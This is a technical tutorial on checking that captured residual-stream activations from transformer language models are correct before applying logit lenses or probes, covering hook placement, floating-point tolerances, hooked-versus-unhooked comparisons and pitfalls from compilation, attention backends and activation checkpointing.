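# Checking that captured residual-stream activations are correct before interpreting them

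## What a residual-stream capture is and what lenses and probes assume about it

A residual-stream capture is a stored copy of the vectors that a transformer language model computes between its input text and its output. Interpretability researchers save these vectors while the model runs and analyse them afterwards to study how the model produces its behaviour. Two common tools are the logit lens, which turns an intermediate vector into a ranking of possible next words, and the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the vector. Both tools accept any list of numbers of the right length, so a copying mistake, such as using the wrong layer, rarely stops the analysis and instead produces a wrong result that looks like an ordinary one.

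### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the decoder-only design behind GPT-style models, in which each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the MLP then works on each position separately. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

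The attention layer and the MLP do not replace the vector they receive. Each computes a new vector of the same width and adds it on. The running total at a position is the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues define as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Its width runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A component output is what one attention layer, attention head or MLP adds to the stream. (An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs, apart from any bias term.)

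In most current models the updates inside a block are:

```
x_mid  = x + Attn(norm(x))
x_next = x_mid + MLP(norm(x_mid))
```

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the block, and norm is a rescaling step. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared this "pre-norm" design with the original "post-norm" one, which normalises after each addition. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard. A pre-norm model normalises only the branch that feeds attention or the MLP, so the captured stream is a plain sum. A post-norm model rescales the stream after every addition, so the captured stream is no longer a plain sum.

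Two kinds of norm are common. For a vector v with d entries:

```
LayerNorm(v)_i = g_i * (v_i - mean(v)) / std(v) + b_i
RMSNorm(v)_i   = g_i * v_i / RMS(v)
RMS(v)         = sqrt((v_1^2 + ... + v_d^2) / d)
```

The gain g and the bias b each have one learned value per coordinate. Implementations usually add a tiny constant, epsilon, inside the square root to prevent division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as a variant that leaves out the mean and takes less compute. They also noted that multiplying v by a positive factor multiplies RMS(v) by the same factor, so the norm's output stays the same, which matters for testing captures.

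A pre-norm model applies one more norm after its last block, the final norm. With W_U for the unembedding and x_L for the residual stream after the last block, the output is:

```
logits = W_U * final_norm(x_L)
```

### A model small enough to check by hand

A toy model with width 2, one token position and two blocks is enough to work through these equations. Its component outputs are given.

| Step | Vector added | Residual stream afterwards |
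|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (1, 1) |
| Block 1, attention | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Block 1, MLP | (0, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Block 2, attention | (−3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Block 2, MLP | (1, 3) | (1, 7) |

The final norm is an RMSNorm with gain (2, 0.5) and no epsilon. The root mean square of (1, 7) is sqrt((1 + 49) / 2) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.2, 1.4), and multiplying by the gain gives the normalised vector (0.4, 0.7).

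The vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Each logit is the dot product of a row with (0.4, 0.7), which gives 0.4 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.1 for C, so the toy model predicts C.

### Hooks and the places where they read

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one module of a model, such as a block or an attention layer, and that runs whenever the module runs. According to the documentation of *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, the hook runs after the module has computed its output, receives the module, the input and the output, and returns either nothing or a new value that replaces the output. A hook that only captures stores a copy of the tensor (the array of numbers) and returns nothing. It needs a copy because a stored reference still points to the model's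 own memory, which a later operation may overwrite. PyTorch returns a handle when a researcher registers a hook, and the hook runs in every later forward pass until someone uses that handle to remove it.

The residual stream can be read at three points in each block: before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, has long called these resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post. In block 1 of the toy model, their values are (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The vector after one block's MLP is the same as the vector before attention in the next block.

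These tensors and the component outputs all have the same shape, so they are easy to confuse. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the hook name attn.hook_out under two headings, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the output of the attention layer. In block 1 of the toy model, those would be (3, 1) and (2, 0). A researcher cannot tell from the name or the shape which of them the cache holds.

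Papers also number layers differently. *How Much is Left?* (2026) counts the embedding as layer 0. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) attaches its hooks to Hugging Face modules, which are numbered from 0 starting at the first block. "Layer 12" therefore means the output of the twelfth block under the first convention, but a hook on the thirteenth block under the second.

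### What the logit lens and the probe take for granted

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post about GPT-2. The idea is to treat an intermediate residual as if it were the last one and ask what the model would predict from it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as the ordinary output formula with every later component output set to zero:

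```
lens(x_l) = W_U * final_norm(x_l)
```

Definitions of the logit lens vary. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use activations after normalisation but before the learned gain, and *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) gives a formula that multiplies the raw residual by the unembedding without any norm. On the toy model's last residual, (1, 7), the full formula gives 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Leaving out the gain gives 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and leaving out the whole norm gives 1, 7 and 8. Token C has the highest value in all three cases, but only the full formula reproduces the model's logits.

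A probe has its own weights. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) defined a probe for image networks as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector from one layer. A separate training run fits W and b without changing the model. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. If a linear classifier can predict a label from h, then h contains information about that label that a linear function can extract.

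Lenses and probes both need a capture that comes from the layer the researcher names. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and takes such results as evidence that the model has extracted truth information by its early to middle layers. If the vectors had come from a different layer, the 94% accuracy would still hold, but the conclusion about where the information arises might be wrong.

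The token position has to be right too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) recorded activations at the last token of the prompt to capture the state of Llama-3.3-70B just before it began to answer. If shorter prompts in a batch are padded at the end, their last index holds a padding token, and a hook will copy that token's vector like any other. Some studies instead average over all positions, so the result depends on which tokens they include.

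The lens normalises its input, so doubling a residual doesn't change the logits. In the toy model, (2, 14) gives the same logits as (1, 7). A probe computes Wh + b without normalising h, so doubling h doubles Wh but not b, which can flip the predicted label. A probe trained and tested on vectors with the same scaling error adapts to it, and the error shows up only when someone uses the probe's weights elsewhere. A cache that mixes raw and normalised states is a common source of mismatched scales. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this confusion by stating that its captures at layers 8, 16, 24 and 36 are block outputs, while layer 47 is the state after the final normalisation.

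Finally, the capture has to come from the prompt and model under study. Jalal-Kamali reused the exact evaluation prompts, but a hosting company's optimised version of Llama had written the original responses, while the probes used activations from a local copy of the weights. As a control, the local copy answered 50 of the same prompts, and 48 of its answers received the same label as the hosted ones. This is decent evidence that the two versions behave alike on this task, but it doesn't show that their activations match.

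### Why a faulty capture is hard to notice

A bad capture often doesn't show up as poor probe results. Jalal-Kamali trained probes to predict whether Llama would answer a request or ask a clarifying question instead. Their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 through layer 76, so someone who hooked layer 60 instead of layer 40 would still have got a plausible result. The study's significance test, which reran the procedure on shuffled labels, would not have revealed the mistake either, because every layer from 4 onward beat the shuffled runs. Even activations from a different model, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, supported an accuracy of 0.72, which the paper attributes to ambiguity in the prompts themselves. *How Much is Left?* found a similar plateau in Qwen3-4B, where probe error levels off over the upper third of the layers.

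A hook on the wrong tensor within a block can be just as hard to notice. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful content on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Mean test accuracy was 0.90 on attention outputs and 0.89 on the residual stream. The gap was wider on data unlike the training set, where accuracy was 0.65 and 0.60, but a researcher with only one of the two results could not tell from it which tensor the hook had copied.

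A probe can reach high accuracy even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training, its random layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. High accuracy shows that the captured numbers contain information about the label, but it doesn't show that they are the intended activations, because many other numbers in and around a model contain that information too.

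The logit lens always returns some token, even when the capture is wrong. Suppose a researcher wants the output of block 2 in the toy model but copies the output of block 1, (3, 3), by mistake. The lens divides by the root mean square of 3, applies the gain and returns logits of 2, 0.5 and 2.5. Token C ranks first, as it should, so the result doesn't reveal the mistake. The embedding (1, 1) gives the same logits, because it differs from (3, 3) only in scale, which the division removes. Strange-looking output doesn't reliably indicate a bad capture either, because the lens can be unreliable at middle layers even when the capture is correct.

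Trained lenses also tolerate activations captured from the wrong layer. The "tuned lens" of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned linear correction for each layer. They found that a correction trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss.

For example, version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library changed the output of its Qwen and Llama layers from a tuple (a Python container of several items) to a bare tensor. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Hook code often takes item 0 of a layer's output. In the tuple, item 0 is the residual stream for the whole batch, but in the bare tensor it is the residual stream for the first prompt alone, and with a batch of one the code may still run without an error. Automatic tests in nnterp, the wrapper library that the paper presents, caught the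 change on the first day.

Four checks test a capture more directly than any downstream score can. The hooked-versus-unhooked comparison runs the model on the same input with and without a no-op hook, which reads an activation without changing it, and checks whether the outputs agree. Logit recovery applies the final norm and the unembedding to the captured last-layer residual and compares the result with the model's own logits. In the toy model, (1, 7) must give 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Identity patching writes a captured residual back where it came from, which should leave the output unchanged. The component-sum check adds the embedding and the separately captured component outputs and compares the total with the captured residual. In the toy model, (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 2) + (−3, 1) + (1, 3) = (1, 7).

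## How to decide whether two activation tensors are equal

Each of the four checks compares two tensors that should hold the same numbers. The values often differ slightly, for example by 0.00003, which could be due to rounding or a small bug. The acceptable difference depends on the number format and on whether the same code produced both tensors.

### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of fraction bits, like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. With m fraction bits, the representable numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are spaced evenly, 2^(e−m) apart, so the spacing doubles at each higher power of two. The hardware normally rounds a result that falls between two representable numbers to the nearer one.

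| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 (double precision) | 52 | 2.2e-16 | 5.7e-14 |
| fp32 (single precision) | 23 | 1.2e-7 | 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 |

bf16 and fp16 both take 16 bits. bf16 covers the same range as fp32 in coarser steps. fp16 has finer steps than bf16, but its largest value is 65,504. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how batch size and number format change captured residuals, and found that Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed the fp16 limit. Every vector captured in fp16 from the middle of the network onwards was NaN ("not a number"). A script that raises an error only when the largest difference exceeds a tolerance will pass two tensors full of NaN, because "NaN is greater than the tolerance" evaluates to false. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) suggests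 using torch.isfinite to detect such values.

Coarse spacing also means that adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. Suppose one coordinate of a bf16 residual stream holds 300 and an MLP adds 0.5. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), the hardware adds two bf16 numbers by shifting the bits of the smaller one right until the exponents match, adding, and rounding. The bits of 0.5 have to shift nine places, but bf16 has only seven fraction bits. The exact sum, 300.5, lies between the neighbouring bf16 values 300 and 302, so it rounds to 300. Captures from before and after the MLP therefore match at this coordinate even though the MLP's output there was not zero.

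*Lost in Rounding* (2026) describes the same effect in the recurrent state of Mamba-style models and calls it "write erasure". Its rule of thumb is that bf16 loses any change smaller than about 2^-9, or 0.2%, of the stored value. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that avoids this loss in the residual stream by converting each sublayer's output to fp32 before adding it. A capture script that converts such a stream to bf16 to save disk space loses the small changes anyway.

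Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Adding 0.5 to 300 four times in bf16 leaves 300, but adding the four 0.5s together first and then adding their sum to 300 gives 302. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16 the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added together first, and exactly 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time. In fp32 both orders give the same result.

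A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and a GPU often splits this sum into parts that it computes in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that GPU kernels (the programs that carry out single operations) split the sum differently depending on the size of the input. The same token can therefore get slightly different values in a batch of 4 and a batch of 8. For this reason, PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results for computations that are mathematically identical. For example, multiplying two batches of matrices and keeping the first product may not give the same bits as multiplying the first pair alone. Results can also differ between CPU and GPU, and between PyTorch releases.

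### Same code on the same input shape

If the order of the sums doesn't change, the result is normally identical to the last bit. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplying two 2,048 by 2,048 bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same product each time. In another test, the first row of a matrix gave a different result when multiplied alone than when multiplied as part of the full matrix. The largest difference was 1,669, but the inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so the sums themselves were very large. The post concludes that a language model's forward pass is deterministic from run to run, and that hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero mainly because the batch size varies with demand.

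A hook that only copies a tensor doesn't change the input shape or the order of any sum, so hooked and unhooked runs should match bit for bit if the setup is deterministic. You can test for determinism by running the plain model twice on the same tokens, with the same batch size, padding and device and with dropout off, and comparing the outputs with `torch.equal`. A few more repeats help, because an operation whose order depends on which GPU core finishes first can give matching results by chance. If the plain runs match, any later difference, however small, points to the hook or to some other change in the setup.

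If the plain runs differ, PyTorch's deterministic mode may help. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) used it with a fixed workspace for the GPU's matrix library. Repeated runs became bit-identical within bf16 and within fp16, but results still differed between the two formats. Khatri points out that deterministic mode also doesn't make results independent of batch size. If two plain runs still differ in this mode, the size of their difference is the noise floor for every later comparison.

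To test how much a change of shape matters, Khatri ran three models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and compared the residuals at the last prompt token. He measured relative error, the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the original vector. In bf16, the median was 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% for Qwen3-8B and 0.5% for Gemma-3-4B. In fp16, it was about eight times smaller, as expected from the format's three extra fraction bits. In fp32, at least 99.9% of the Llama and Qwen vectors were bitwise identical across batch sizes, but none of the Gemma vectors were, so fp32 alone doesn't make batch size irrelevant. Gemma ran on a different kind of GPU, so the difference could be due to the model or the hardware.

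Both runs also have to use the same text. In the same study, changing the batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs had different tokens. Once the tokens differ, the captures come from different inputs, so it is safer to generate a response once and feed the same tokens to both runs.

### Different implementations need a tolerance

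Bitwise equality is too strict a test when a researcher compares a rewritten model with its reference model or recomputes the logits outside the model, because mathematically equivalent calculations may add numbers in different orders. In the forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, the original poster ran the small model OPT-125m in fp16 through two libraries on the same kind of GPU. The log probabilities of individual tokens differed by between 0.00002 and 0.0065, and the differences almost disappeared in fp32.

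TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives the noise levels its developers see when they compare their wrapper with the original Hugging Face model:

| Format and attention code | Largest absolute difference to expect |
|---|---|
| fp32, eager attention | typically under 5e-5; suspicious from 1e-4 |
| fp32, SDPA | under 5e-4 |
| bf16, eager attention | under 1e-2 |

The guide recommends using fp32 and eager attention on both sides of the comparison, starting with a single token and moving to longer inputs once that matches. Eager attention computes each step separately in ordinary PyTorch code. SDPA, PyTorch's combined attention function, adds noise because it does its own internal sums.

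These limits are absolute, so they don't suit very large activations. Near 1,000, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.00006 apart, so a single rounding step exceeds 5e-5. Near 300, different bf16 numbers are at least 2 apart, so two values pass a limit of 0.01 only if they are equal. For large coordinates, counting the steps between the two values is more informative. In Khatri's batch-size comparisons, a typical entry moved by two to four steps in both 16-bit formats.

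PyTorch's own comparison function, torch.testing.assert_close, combines an absolute and a relative tolerance. It accepts an entry if

```
|actual - expected| <= atol + rtol * |expected|
```

The defaults depend on the format:

| Format | rtol | atol | Difference allowed at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1.6e-2 | 1e-5 | 4.8 |
| fp16 | 1e-3 | 1e-5 | 0.3 |
| fp32 | 1.3e-6 | 1e-5 | 0.0004 |
| fp64 | 1e-7 | 1e-7 | 0.00003 |

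The blogger drisspg (2025) compared the default relative tolerances with the largest error that a single rounding can cause, and found no good explanation for their exact values. The tolerance is about 4 times that error for bf16, 22 times for fp32 and 900 million times for fp64. These defaults don't reflect the error that builds up over a whole forward pass. A correct fp32 wrapper can fail the default test because a logit near zero may differ by 4e-5, which is within TransformerLens' normal range but four times the default atol. Setting both tolerances to zero makes the test bitwise.

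A tensor's dtype can also overstate its precision. If a script captures bf16 activations and saves them as fp32, the values keep their bf16 rounding errors, but assert_close will apply the much stricter fp32 tolerance. Matrix multiplications in TF32, a fast mode on recent NVIDIA GPUs, use only the first 10 fraction bits of each input, yet their output is still labelled fp32. PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplications by default, but any script can switch it on, so the test record should include the setting.

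Thinking Machines warns against loosening the tolerance until a comparison that failed by a small margin passes. It takes little effort to find out whether the difference is a real bug.

### Telling a small bug from rounding error

Rerunning both implementations in fp64 instead of fp32 shows whether a difference between their activations comes from a bug or from rounding. According to TransformerLens, a difference caused by a bug stays the same size, while rounding error shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude. Rounding error shrinks this much because fp64 has 29 more fraction bits than fp32, which makes its spacing 2^29 (about 500 million) times finer. A wrong constant or a missing operation has the same effect in either format.

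The toy model from the previous section shows why comparing in fp64 is useful. Its last residual is (1, 7), with a mean square of 25, and its final norm has no epsilon. Suppose a rewritten version adds an epsilon of 1e-5 by mistake. The root mean square rises from 5 to 5.000001, and the logit for token C falls from 1.1 to 1.09999978. The difference of 2.2e-7 is less than two fp32 steps, far below any of the limits above, and looks like rounding error. In fp64 the difference is still 2.2e-7, while rounding error would be around 1e-16.

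A bug this small doesn't matter at this position, but at a position where the mean square of the residual is 0.001, the same epsilon shrinks the normalised vector by 0.5%. Rounding noise is mostly harmless to probes. When Khatri applied the same probes to prompt activations from two different configurations, only 0.076% of the verdicts changed. A tight tolerance is therefore useful mainly for catching bugs that could be mistaken for rounding noise.

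The fp64 test requires the whole calculation to run in double precision, but a norm layer with a hard-coded conversion to fp32 brings back single-precision rounding. The fp64 defaults of assert_close are also far too loose for this test, since they allow differences of 1e-7 and more, so the researcher should look at the size of the difference itself. Memory can also be a problem, because the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 64 GB in fp64, but a smaller model with the same architecture will often expose the same bug.

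Once the test has revealed a bug, comparing the two models block by block narrows down where it is. Rounding alone should not produce a sudden jump in error between blocks. In Khatri's prompt data, relative error grew by a median of about 1% per block, and the deeper blocks were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as block 3.

### Expert routing amplifies small errors

Mixture-of-experts models are an exception to this smooth growth. Each mixture-of-experts block contains several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Suppose a router keeps two experts, and the second and third best score 1.2004 and 1.2001. A rounding error of 0.0004 in either score can reverse their order, so that a different expert contributes to the residual stream. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*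 (2026) calls the gap at the cut-off the routing margin. If the margin were 0.5, the same error would not change which experts run.

TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in half precision. The absolute error of the logits, compared with the original model's, had a standard deviation of about 2e-3, so some logits will have been off by more than that. The page suggests loading the weights without preprocessing or using a more precise format.

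Expert swaps can be common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two software engines, one built for inference and one for training. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Forcing the training engine to reuse the inference engine's choices of expert halved the divergence between the engines' output probabilities, bringing it nearly to the level of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

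This method was meant for training, but it suggests a way to test captures. The first step is to record which experts each run selects and count the disagreements separately from the numerical error. The second is to impose the same choices on both runs and compare the residual-stream activations with the usual tolerance. Leaving out the tokens whose experts differ is less reliable, because attention carries the effects of those differences to later positions.

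### Why cosine similarity hides errors, and what to report instead

Cosine similarity, a popular measure of agreement between activation vectors, can be close to 1 even when most of the coordinates are wrong. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and a value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. If a vector has one coordinate equal to 1,000 and 999 equal to 1, a fault could set those 999 to zero, wiping out 99.9% of the coordinates. The dot product of the two versions is 1,000,000 and their lengths are about 1,000.5 and 1,000, so the cosine similarity is about 0.9995, which would pass a threshold of 0.999.

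| Measure | 999 small entries set to 0 | Signs of the 999 flipped | Whole vector doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.9995 | 0.9980 | 1 |
| Relative error | 3.2% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Largest absolute error | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Relative error without the large coordinate | 100% | 200% | 100% |

Cosine similarity barely changes when the error is small. If the error is at right angles to the vector and r times as long, the cosine similarity is 1/sqrt(1 + r²), or roughly 1 − r²/2 for small r, so a 3% error lowers it by less than 0.0005. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, although a scaling error can change a probe's classification. Relative error is better, but a single large coordinate can still dominate it.

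Real residual streams contain such coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are single huge values at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at most tokens. In two LLaMA2 models, the two shared no coordinates. Massive activations often occur at the first token. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that they typically appear in early layers and then persist through the residual stream, so they affect comparisons at nearly every depth. They are also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the models developed the same start-token outlier inside it.

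Two vectors that share a huge entry have high cosine similarity even if their other entries differ. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this to explain why outlier tokens from different images have high cosine similarity. In a capture test, the first tokens of two different prompts may therefore seem to match.

A useful comparison therefore reports, for each layer:

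- the largest absolute error, with the position and coordinate where it occurs
- the relative error at each position, with the median and the worst case
- the largest error in each coordinate, divided by that coordinate's root mean square over all positions (dividing by individual entries would give huge values wherever an entry is close to zero)

The outlier coordinates should be reported on a separate line and left out of the other figures. It is best to choose them from the reference tensor before looking at any differences, for instance by taking the coordinates whose largest value exceeds 100 times the median magnitude.

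The first token needs a separate line for the same reason. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the residual has norm 1,000 at the first token and norm 10 at each of the others. If a faulty capture is correct at the first token but returns zeros everywhere else, the relative error over the whole tensor is only 10%, even though it is 100% at 99 of the 100 positions.

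## Comparing the model's output with and without hooks

A hook that captures activations should leave the model's output unchanged. A researcher can test this by running the same tokens with and without the hook and comparing the logits. The same comparison can show whether a wrapped or rewritten model computes the same function as the original.

### The procedure

The test takes four forward passes on the same tokens, with the same settings throughout:

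```
saved = []
def read_only(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved.append(h.detach().clone())       # returns nothing

plain_1 = model(tokens).logits.clone()
plain_2 = model(tokens).logits.clone()
handles = [b.register_forward_hook(read_only) for b in blocks]
hooked  = model(tokens).logits.clone()
for handle in handles: handle.remove()
after   = model(tokens).logits.clone()
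```

If the two plain runs match bit for bit, the other two runs should match them too. Otherwise, the difference between the plain runs is the noise floor.

The comparison should cover every logit at every position. No attention follows the last block, so a hook that corrupts position 3 of that block's output changes only the logits at position 3, and a check of just the final position would miss the error. A short prompt uses less memory. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt produces about half a gigabyte of fp32 logits.

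| Hooked run against plain | Run after removal against plain | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The hooks did not affect the output |
| Different | Same | A hook changed an activation, or the hooked run used a different setting |
| Different | Different | A hook is still attached, or the capture code changed the weights or a setting |
| Same | Different | The clean-up code changed something |

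### How a hook changes the model by accident

PyTorch replaces a module's output with any value that the hook returns, and in Python it is easy to return something by accident. This one-line hook looks harmless:

```
lambda module, inputs, output: cache.setdefault(name, output)
```

Python's `setdefault` stores the output if the name is new, then returns the value cached under that name. On the first prompt, the hook returns the output unchanged. On the second, it returns the first prompt's activations, and the model continues from those. If the two prompts have the same length, the run finishes without an error. A test that repeats one prompt will never catch this bug, so the hooked run should include a different second prompt of the same length, and its output should be compared with that prompt's output without hooks.

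A hook can also overwrite the model's activations by changing a tensor in place. For example, a hook might convert the residual to fp32 with `h = output.float()` and then subtract the mean with `h -= h.mean(-1, keepdim=True)`. This is safe in a bf16 model, where `.float()` makes a copy, but in an fp32 model `.float()` returns the same tensor, so the subtraction alters the residual stream. The test should therefore use the same number format as the real captures.

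In a model with LayerNorm, this bug changes the residual stream but alters the logits only by rounding error, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. A bitwise comparison of the logits will usually catch the bug, but one with a tolerance would miss it.

Editing the hook's input is risky too. According to an older version of PyTorch's documentation, such an edit doesn't affect the module's own forward pass, because the hook runs afterwards. But the tensor may still be used elsewhere. In the toy model from the first section, the residual stream enters block 2 as (3, 3). If a hook on the norm before attention divides its input by 3 in place, the norm has already run, so attention still adds (−3, 1). The block adds this to the edited stream, (1, 1), and gets (−2, 2) instead of (0, 4).

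Hooks from earlier experiments cause a different problem. If a script crashes between attaching and removing a hook, the hook stays on the model. Running a notebook cell twice can attach a second set of hooks and overwrite the variable that held the first set's handles. If a leftover hook is already attached when the test starts, it affects all four runs equally, so their outputs still match. A researcher can catch this by saving the plain logits from a fresh Python process and comparing them with the logits from later sessions. Reloading the model may not be enough, because PyTorch also has global hooks, which run on every module in the process, including those of models loaded later.

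### Settings that change the computation during capture

Some measurements change how the model computes. A common example is requesting attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The eager code calculates these weights as a separate tensor, but SDPA does not return them. According to a 2024 version of the transformers documentation, preserved in Hugging Face's *[BERT] Add support for sdpa*, a model set to SDPA falls back to eager attention and prints a warning when someone sets `output_attentions=True`. The run with attention weights then uses different code from the plain run, and the logits differ slightly.

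The difference has also been larger than rounding error. Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* repaired a bug in which asking Llama for attention weights produced a wrong attention mask, which is meant to stop each position from attending to later ones. The fix also covered Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo, which used copies of the same masking code, and added tests that SDPA and eager outputs match.

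According to Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, current versions of transformers attach their own forward hooks to collect hidden states and attention weights. A run with `output_hidden_states=True` therefore uses hooks, so the plain runs should leave both that option and `output_attentions` off. If a study needs attention weights, the safest choice is to select eager attention explicitly for all four runs.

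Hugging Face's *Attention backends* states that all attention implementations perform the same computation, but Gemma 2 has been an exception. It uses a softcap, a function that limits how large attention scores can get. Hugging Face's *Default to 'eager' attention implementation* records that the library made eager attention the default for Gemma 2 so that the softcap would apply. Switching such a model to an implementation without the softcap changes what the model computes.

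Researchers can also write their own attention function, for instance to record what happens inside a layer. Hugging Face warns that researchers who do this must also register a matching mask function under the same name. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and the model may attend to later tokens without raising an error. Researchers can test for this by changing the last token of a prompt and checking that the logits at all earlier positions stay the same.

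**Compilation.** `torch.compile` turns a model's Python code into faster code. It used to ignore hooks. The documentation page *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023, last updated January 2026) explains that hooks should now work if a researcher attaches them before compiling and does not change them afterwards. By default, the compiled model does not check whether the hooks have changed, so a hook added later may never run, and a removed one may keep running. The commit message of *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default* calls these "silent correctness issues".

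Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` makes the compiled model check for changed hooks and recompile, which slows it somewhat. An early-2025 draft of the same documentation, PyTorch's *torch.compiler nn module*, contradicts the current page by saying that the compiled model detects added and removed hooks. Because the two versions disagree, capturing activations from the uncompiled model is simplest. If the study has to use the compiled model, the two models' logits should agree to within rounding error.

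A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it without running the Python code again, so the Python part of a hook runs only during recording. If the hook copies a tensor on the GPU during recording, every replay repeats the copy and writes it to the same memory. A researcher who saves a reference to that memory for each prompt ends up with many references to the last prompt's activations, even though the logits for every prompt are correct.

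Training code often saves memory through activation checkpointing, which discards activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. The recomputation can run the hooks a second time. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, train lenses on models of up to 70 billion parameters and describe how their hook system, Hookbox, handles this. The training code turns on a flag during the recomputation, and while the flag is on, each hook returns the output without processing it.

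Without such a flag, a script that appends captures to a list can end up with 64 entries for a model with 32 blocks. The backward pass recomputes the blocks starting from the last, so the final entry in the list may come from block 1. The four-run test can't reveal the problem, because the logits are the same either way and passes without gradients never trigger the recomputation. Counting the entries after one full training step reveals it.

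A hook can safely skip the recomputation only if it reads activations without changing them. If a hook changes an activation in the forward pass but skips the recomputation, the backward pass calculates gradients from the unchanged activation.

### Keeping the hook attached in control runs

Experiments that alter activations on purpose need a control as well. Ferrara (2026) tested whether language models can report changes to their own computation in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Hooks altered activations in eight open-weight models, and the models then answered questions about whether anything had changed. Each intervention had a paired sham run, with the same item and questions but no intervention. A model that always reports a change would appear to detect every intervention, but it scores at chance because it gives the same answer in the sham runs.

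Over 11,216 pairs, the models' reports separated interventions from shams with an AUROC of about 0.5007. AUROC is the chance that a random intervention run gets a higher score than a random sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Linear probes on the activations did much better, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in the two models Ferrara tested them on.

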